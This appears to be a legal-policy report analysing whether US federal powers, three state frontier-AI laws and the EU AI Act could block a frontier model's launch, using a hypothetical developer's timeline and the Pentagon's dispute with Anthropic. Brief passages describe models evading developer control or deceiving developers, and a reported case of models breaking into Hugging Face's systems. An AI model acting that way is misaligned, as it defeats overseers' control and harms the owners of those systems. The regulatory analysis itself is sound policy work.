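The government's best reply is that judges defer to it more on national security, and that a statute can clearly grant a power without mentioning AI. Both points are fair, but judges mostly defer to officials on how dangerous something is, rather than on whether Congress gave them the power to act. No agency has tried to require approval before an AI model's release, so no court has ruled on such a requirement.

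Congress wrote the remaining powers for other purposes, and they differ a good deal in what triggers them and how much they can stop.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | When it can act | What it can order | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | President | A national defence need | Before or after launch | Priority for government orders, disclosure of information | Courts, Congress |
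| Emergency economic powers | President, usually through the Treasury or Commerce Department | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Before or after launch | A ban on transactions with a foreign interest | Courts, Congress |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually after launch | An end to the practice | Courts |
| Private lawsuit | A judge | An actual or imminent injury | Usually after launch | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Higher courts |
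| Supply-chain designation | Defense secretary or another agency head | A risk to government systems | Before or after launch | Exclusion from certain government contracts | Courts, the official who made it |

### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reporting duty

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials and services, punish hoarding of scarce materials, collect information from industry and make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. Its main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

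The Act helps the government get things, so it is a poor tool for keeping them from everyone else. Mark and Scher doubt that model weights could count as a scarce material, since anyone who has them can copy them freely. They accept that a broad reading might let the president make cloud companies favour customers the government has vetted, which could slow a developer that rents its computers. A president could also argue that allocating a service to one user always withholds it from another. But if the real purpose of a defence order was to keep a product off the market, a court would probably recognise that.

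In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought more access to Anthropic's model, warning that he might use the Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions on military use.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had used the Act more modestly, relying on its power to collect information. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. They did not have to wait for an answer. The invented developer, whose model used three times that much compute, would have had to report its hacking results but could still have launched on 1 March.

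Critics said Biden had stretched a law about present defence needs to cover future dangers from AI. Nobody took the argument to court before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so it remains untested. The duty gave officials the kind of early warning they now get from developers who cooperate voluntarily.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on this Act to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The department could probably ban a Chinese developer from offering a hosted model there in much the same way.

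The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be much harder to use against an American company selling to Americans. The government might point to the company's foreign investors or customers, but it would still have to explain why the threat came from abroad. The Act also exempts "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer who wanted to publish weights would invoke it too, though no court has decided whether weights qualify.

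The government's main advantage here is that judges rarely question a president's decision that an emergency exists. They do examine what the Act allows in an emergency, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

### Consumer protection and private lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a developer promised customers in its safety framework that it would hold back a model with certain capabilities, then launched one anyway, the FTC could argue the developer had deceived them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because a likely injury is enough, the FTC could in theory ask a judge for an injunction before launch.

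The Federal Trade Commission has taken an AI system out of use before. In a 2023 settlement, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The case against a model that might help hackers is weaker because Rite Aid had already harmed people. It is weaker still with the present Commission, which in December 2025 cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that users could have used to write fake reviews.

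Private plaintiffs face a similar timing problem. To win a permanent injunction, they generally have to show that they have suffered an injury that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardships favours them and that an order would not harm the public interest. Before launch, they would have to prove that the model was about to injure them in particular, even though nobody outside the company had used it.

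After launch, people harmed by a model can sue for damages under product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned defects in its design. The parties settled in early 2026, so there is no appeal ruling for other courts to follow. The prospect of damages may well make developers more careful, but they still decide whether a launch is worth the risk.

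A court could also order a model's removal for reasons unrelated to safety. In its 2023 copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Procurement power has affected a frontier developer more than any of these, but it did not halt a release. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions.

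On 27 February 2026 Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes.

The older statute, section 3252 of the military code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the section does not let the secretary bar a company from other agencies or make all defense contractors stop dealing with it. Just Security had made much the same point, writing that the section "is not a sanctions authority". Under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the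 federal appeals court in Washington.

Neither statute stops a company from selling a model to the public. Anthropic was fighting the designation when it released Mythos Preview to its partners in April and Fable 5 to everyone in June. By then, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos.

The measures threatened the company's income. Anthropic told the district court that reinstating them would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut this. A developer more dependent on government contracts might change its launch plans to avoid such a loss. But the Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its model too much, so the same threat could also push a developer to be less careful.

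### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the California court, ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond section 3252. The official rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access or switch off its models once they were running on Pentagon systems.

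Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as it always had been. Lawfare pointed out that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. That Act covers attempts to sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that this wording does not require a bad motive, so only Anthropic's conduct matters. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department finds unreasonable.

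CCIA, a technology industry group, had supported Anthropic in the case, but Henderson's description seems to follow from the majority's reasoning. Usage limits are ordinary terms in AI contracts, and few suppliers could be sure which ones the Pentagon would tolerate.

Both rulings can stand because the two courts applied different statutes, but they are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found violations of free speech and due process, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under either the 2018 Act or the Constitution, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

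On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force and the section 3252 designation does not, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling.

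### When a gate would restrain speech

If Congress required approval before a model's release, developers would probably challenge the requirement under the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a government measure that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

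The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. No higher court ruled on the decision, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

An order banning the publication of one model would most resemble these cases, if a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think a licensing system would fare better. Courts accept licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. The August 2026 framework would struggle to meet these conditions if it were compulsory, because its criteria are secret and it has no known appeal process.

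Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. The closest case is that of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who in the 1990s needed an export licence to publish his encryption software. A federal appeals panel called the licensing scheme a prior restraint on speech, because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. But the panel did not extend this reasoning to the machine-readable version of a program, and its ruling never became binding precedent.

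Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect the code that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, which are numbers that control a machine. The First Amendment does protect music, even when it is stored as numbers that nobody can read. But a music file contains one particular work, while weights can produce almost any text a user asks for. The user may have a stronger claim, because the First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers.

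The strength of the speech claim depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of a hosted model receive readable answers, so they have a fairly good claim to be exchanging speech, and the government can cut off access later if something goes wrong. With open weights, the speech claim is weaker and the harm is irreversible. An approval requirement limited to open weights might therefore be easier to defend in court than one covering hosted models, although Mark and Scher would analyse both as forms of licensing.

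The content of the test matters too. Judges are strictest with rules that depend on what speech says, and a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is arguably such a rule. A test of whether the model can break into computers is more about what the software does, which would help the government against the hypothetical developer. Courts have let stand comparable restrictions on software that defeats copy protection and on computer files for making untraceable guns.

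A law can sometimes survive even the strictest test. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is loose, because that law concerned help given directly to listed groups, while a developer publishes to everyone. The Supreme Court has never decided whether model weights or a model's answers are speech. The judge in the Character.AI case said only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

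### Fair process and slow rules

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government takes away liberty or property, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to licensing, provided the law states what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company waiting for its first approval generally has a weaker claim than one facing the withdrawal of an approved product, so due process may be less of an obstacle to a decision before launch than to a recall.

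In an emergency, the government can act first and give the company a hearing soon afterwards. Lin rejected that justification for the measures against Anthropic because the government had shown no urgency. Officials would have a much stronger argument if attackers were already using a model to hack hospitals.

A new agency would also need time to write its rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, public comment usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and a second review can take another 90. If both reviews take the full 90 days, these steps add up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rules and answer the comments. A court can then strike down rules it finds arbitrary.

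Congress could shorten these steps or exempt the agency from some of them, and existing law already has exceptions for military matters and emergencies. The steps would delay the rules rather than each model, so the greater danger is that the tests would be out of date when they took effect. An agency that could change its tests without a new rule would avoid this, but developers would then have less warning of the tests their models had to pass.

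## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not told any agency to regulate frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for these models. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None lets an official refuse a launch, although the California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that would have made some launches illegal.

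### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, listed in AGORA's copy of the law. They include how the company sets its thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company whose framework describes a lax review complies by carrying out that review.

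The transparency report is due by the time of launch. Every frontier developer must state basic facts in it, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include its summaries of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in its system card, and it may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

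"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
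- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a model that gives expert help to a person making a weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own. A model that made criminal hackers much faster while they directed it might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage they did.

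Incident reporting after launch has a similar gap. Stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if somebody dies or is injured. Without a death or injury, an incident counts only if it involves catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in June 2026, because no injuries were reported.

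An earlier draft might have covered that case, because in July 2025 it included loss of control that caused financial or property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). According to a later analysis by the committee, legislators then limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a clause that would have made a developer explain why it was launching a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

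Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur it by failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger.

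### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and main documents now match those in California's SB 53. They match because Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then won back some stronger terms.

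The amended text, which the New York State Senate published as S8828, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and write detailed rules. The office may also give other government bodies developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. California's information-sharing clause covers incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention these summaries.

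New York prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the model's safety. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office may add reporting and publication requirements, but this probably doesn't give it the power to approve models.

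Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, while the framework and audit duties start a year later. Transparency and incident reports probably start in 2027 too, because the Act does not give them a later date.

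The auditor checks once a year whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the developer 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy. An audit may well expose a careless release, but possibly many months later, and the auditor cannot delay the next release.

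| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Needed by launch | Framework and transparency report | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same as New York, with the framework from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
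| If death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Express power to stop a launch | None | None | None |

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison also fits California and New York. But investors can avoid a disclosed risk by not buying the shares, while a cyberattack carried out with a model can harm people who never used it.

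### How the ban on dangerous releases disappeared

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone much further. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer could not have released a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines critical harm to include mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Those attacks counted even if a human carried them out with precise instructions from the model.

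The ban would also have applied to the company's internal use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. SB 53, by contrast, leaves internal deployment to the developer's framework. The attorney general could have sought an injunction to enforce the ban.

Even so, SB 1047 would not have required state approval before release. Developers would have assessed the risk themselves and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance as late as 30 days after release. To stop a dangerous model before then, the state would have had to learn about it some other way and persuade a judge to intervene.

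The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included the developer's own use. The attorney general could seek an injunction, as well as penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

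Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the original article with one that contains neither the ban nor the injunction clause. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) had reported the ban's removal during the negotiations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, so the $3 million for later violations was a compromise.

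The two governors objected for different reasons. Hochul wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. He added that leaving out smaller models could give the public a false sense of security. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's place as a global hub (CalChamber (2024)).

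Supporters thought the danger was close enough to justify a ban. The RAISE Act's sponsors pointed to OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices do so, according to a memo on the New York State Senate's website. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, called its veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, GZERO Media reported.

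Hochul's objection is the stronger of the two. Under the RAISE Act's ban, a company could not have known before launch what a court would later call unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to dangerous products, and SB 1047 listed factors for them to consider, including how the developer's precautions compared with those of similar companies. A legislature worried about vagueness could have kept the ban and made its standard more precise.

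The main difference between the two bills is that SB 53 makes developers describe their precautions and keep to them, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide that the precautions were inadequate. Newsom's point about model size doesn't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, because both use the same 10^26 threshold. SB 53 even acknowledges that smaller models may become dangerous and need further legislation.

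Newsom also wanted more evidence first. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but said the rules should follow from an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The paper argues against treating the law as final, even though one of its co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group. It also reports that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws. This makes the case for waiting weaker than it was in 2024.

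Industry has been much more comfortable with disclosure than with a ban. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, though Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version. Both companies supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. This support may mean the bill's audits are well designed, or that they pose little threat to launches.

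### Whether a court could still stop a launch

None of the three laws mentions an injunction against a launch, but all preserve remedies under other laws. In California, the obvious source of such a remedy is the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business's unlawful conduct, whether current or planned. A breach of almost any other statute can count as unlawful. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a launch that breaks the framework would seem to be unlawful too.

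The developer would reply that the legislature deliberately chose fines over injunctions, because SB 1047 had an injunction clause and SB 53 provides injunctions only for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. That is a reasonable reading, but California courts usually want clearer evidence before they rule out the Unfair Competition Law. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court let customers use that law to sue a bank for violating a federal statute, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue for damages under the statute itself. The clause in SB 53 that reserves enforcement to the attorney general covers only the civil penalty.

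The California attorney general could probably ask for an injunction, and would have a fair chance of getting one if a developer had clearly breached its own framework. Breaches may often be unclear, because frameworks use words such as "sufficiently" and leave the developer to apply them. Even for a clear breach, a judge could enforce only the promises the developer had made, however weak, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed the judge to find them inadequate.

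New York's attorney general has a comparable power against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law. It would be harder to use before a launch, when the developer has not yet done anything illegal. The developer could also point out that the legislature deleted an express injunction clause from the RAISE Act. In Illinois, the attorney general might argue that a developer deceives consumers by breaking its published framework. No court has ruled on any of these theories in a case about a frontier model.

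### Enforcement and federal opposition

No state is publicly known to have sued a developer under these laws. New York and Illinois cannot sue yet, and California's law is less than a year old. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

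There is no public sign that the attorney general acted on the complaint. A similar dispute now would probably concern the separate framework that OpenAI adopted for legal purposes in May. The episode shows that in an enforcement case, the state and the company might argue over a sentence the company wrote.

According to Singer and colleagues, California must also decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The public may learn more in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed.

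A December 2025 executive order from the Trump administration sought to limit state AI laws by having the Justice Department sue states and by withholding federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, and Illinois followed seven months later.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though Congress can override one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House asked Congress again in March 2026 to override state laws, but Congress had not done so by early December. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

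The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53. It could argue that the law burdens a national market, but the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. A First Amendment challenge may be more likely to succeed. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A summary of a model's test results is more factual than such a report, which would help California defend SB 53.

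Congress could also replace parts of these laws with the states' consent. All three states let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, once state officials have designated that rule. Illinois will accept only a federal system that includes independent audits.

### The March launch under SB 53

The invented developer has all the duties of a large developer, and its transparency report is due by the day it deploys the model. Giving the model to government testers in January doesn't count as deployment, but giving it to trusted partners on 15 February for their own work probably does. The report would then have to be online by that day, two weeks before the public launch. If the company has customers in New York and Illinois, it also needs disclosure statements on file in those states.

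The hacking results belong in the report if they suggest that the model could carry out a catastrophic attack largely on its own. If the model is dangerous only when a skilled attacker directs it, the company could argue that SB 53 does not require it to assess that risk.

If the framework has no hacking threshold, the company can report an alarming result accurately and still launch on schedule. If the framework requires the company to wait for better safeguards, launching without them is a violation. The penalty is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. The state might count several violations, since the law doesn't specify how to count them. But a company that expected to earn much more than the fine from the launch could decide to go ahead and pay it, so an injunction would be a far more serious threat.

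The company could also change its framework. If it removed the hacking threshold on 14 February, SB 53 would give it until 16 March to publish the new version and its reasons, two weeks after the model went on sale. Nothing in the law clearly forbids this change, though the company could not legally mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime, and a judge might be suspicious of the timing.

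The attorney general would need to learn all this before 15 February, most likely from an employee who assesses such risks and whom SB 53 protects for speaking up. A late injunction could still make the company withdraw a hosted model. If the company plans to publish the weights, the attorney general would have to get the injunction before they went online.

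## What the EU AI Act requires before and after release

The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) is stricter than the three state laws, which let developers choose their own precautions. It requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models pose, and the European Commission can fine them or demand that they take a model off the EU market. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's consent before they release a model.

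The Act applies to any company (a "provider") that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but those with models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, could not investigate providers or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

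### From notification to launch

Suppose the invented developer began its main training run on 1 September 2026 and releases the model in Europe on the same dates as in the United States, to trusted partners on 15 February 2027 and to the public on 1 March.

The company's first duty comes almost six months before the public launch. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute criterion, or of the date when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company planning to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP knows before training starts that it will pass the 10^25 threshold about a thirtieth of the way through, so it must notify the Commission by 15 September. The notification includes an estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't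 sign code of practice*.

The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It would probably lose that argument if the model is good at hacking. But Article 52 does not delay the launch while the Commission considers the argument, and it does not allow the Commission to reject the model itself.

An American company also needs a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market. Article 54 requires the representative to check that the company has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties. A representative who believes the company is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office. If that happened in late February, the company could not lawfully launch in the EU until it found a replacement. This is a fairly weak obstacle because the company chooses and pays the representative.

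Article 55 creates most of the work before launch. It requires providers to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act covers these duties in a few lines, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted its part on safety and security. Companies can show compliance without following the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta refused.

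A signatory must describe its approach to risk in a framework. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. Every signatory must assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. So a signatory whose own safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks must still assess that risk for the AI Office.

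The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set itself. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead. Outside evaluators, who have no veto, usually have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators.

So far this resembles California's system, in which the company also decides for itself whether to release a model. But Article 55 itself requires companies to mitigate risks, so if a company's criteria are too lax, the Commission can argue that it has broken the Act even though it fully followed its own framework. In this respect the Act is closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. However, the Commission may never form a view on the criteria, and a developer can release a model without waiting for one.

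The last document is the model report, which explains the risks the company found and what it did about them. The company must write the report before the model goes on the market, which is the deadline BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives, and the AI Office must have access to it by launch. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The Code lets the AI Office refuse the extra time but not block the launch.

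Supplying a model free of charge can still count as placing it on the market, under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. So if one of the trusted partners is a European bank, the model is probably placed on the market on 15 February, the date used in the timetable below. If all the partners are outside the EU, the last three deadlines fall two weeks later.

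| Date | What the developer must have done | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Notified the Commission | Article 52 |
| 13 October 2026 | Finished its framework | Code of Practice |
| 15 February 2027 | Appointed an EU representative | Article 54 |
| 15 February 2027 | Assessed and mitigated the risks, and given the AI Office at least an interim model report | Article 55 and Code of Practice |
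| 8 March 2027 | Delivered the full model report, if it sent an interim one | Code of Practice |

The launch goes ahead on schedule even if the AI Office never replies to any of this. The Office could receive the full report a week after the public launch.

### Why models do not go through conformity assessment

The Act does require a check before sale for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or help run power grids. In this check, called a conformity assessment, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

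Under Article 43, providers do the assessment themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a public authority) unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. AI that is part of a medical device or other regulated product goes through the existing checks for that product, which often involve a notified body too.

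An assessment can block a launch if an outside assessor must agree, but a company that does its own assessment has to wait only until it finishes.

No provider currently has to do either under the Act's high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Both dates appear in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The omnibus also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

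The omnibus did not loosen the rules for frontier models. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes and finds that none rolled back a duty already in force. The Commission's consolidated text shows no amendments to Article 52 or to the main enforcement provisions, Articles 91 to 93.

One technical reason for treating models differently is that a conformity assessment judges a system for its intended purpose. An assessor can check whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of them unknown to its developer. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the proposal, and they added separate duties for the models underlying such products.

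The recitals, which set out the legislators' reasoning, do not discuss an approval step for models, so any explanation of why the Act lacks one is partly inference. Politics probably mattered as much as technical considerations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct, while the European Parliament wanted obligations in the law. The Act combines the two approaches, with short legal duties and a code that spells them out. Governments that were reluctant to accept even these duties were unlikely to accept a licensing requirement.

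There was also no agreed test that a model could pass or fail. A code is easier to update than a statute, which helps when testing methods change every few months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. This supports the choice of a code, though a legislature could have required approval and left the details of the test to a code.

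### From a request for information to a recall

Since August 2026, the Commission has had powers ranging from asking questions to removing a model from the market. None has a fixed overall timetable, but some have a minimum period.

| Power | Trigger | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to assess compliance | Set in each request |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a possible systemic risk | Set in each request for access |
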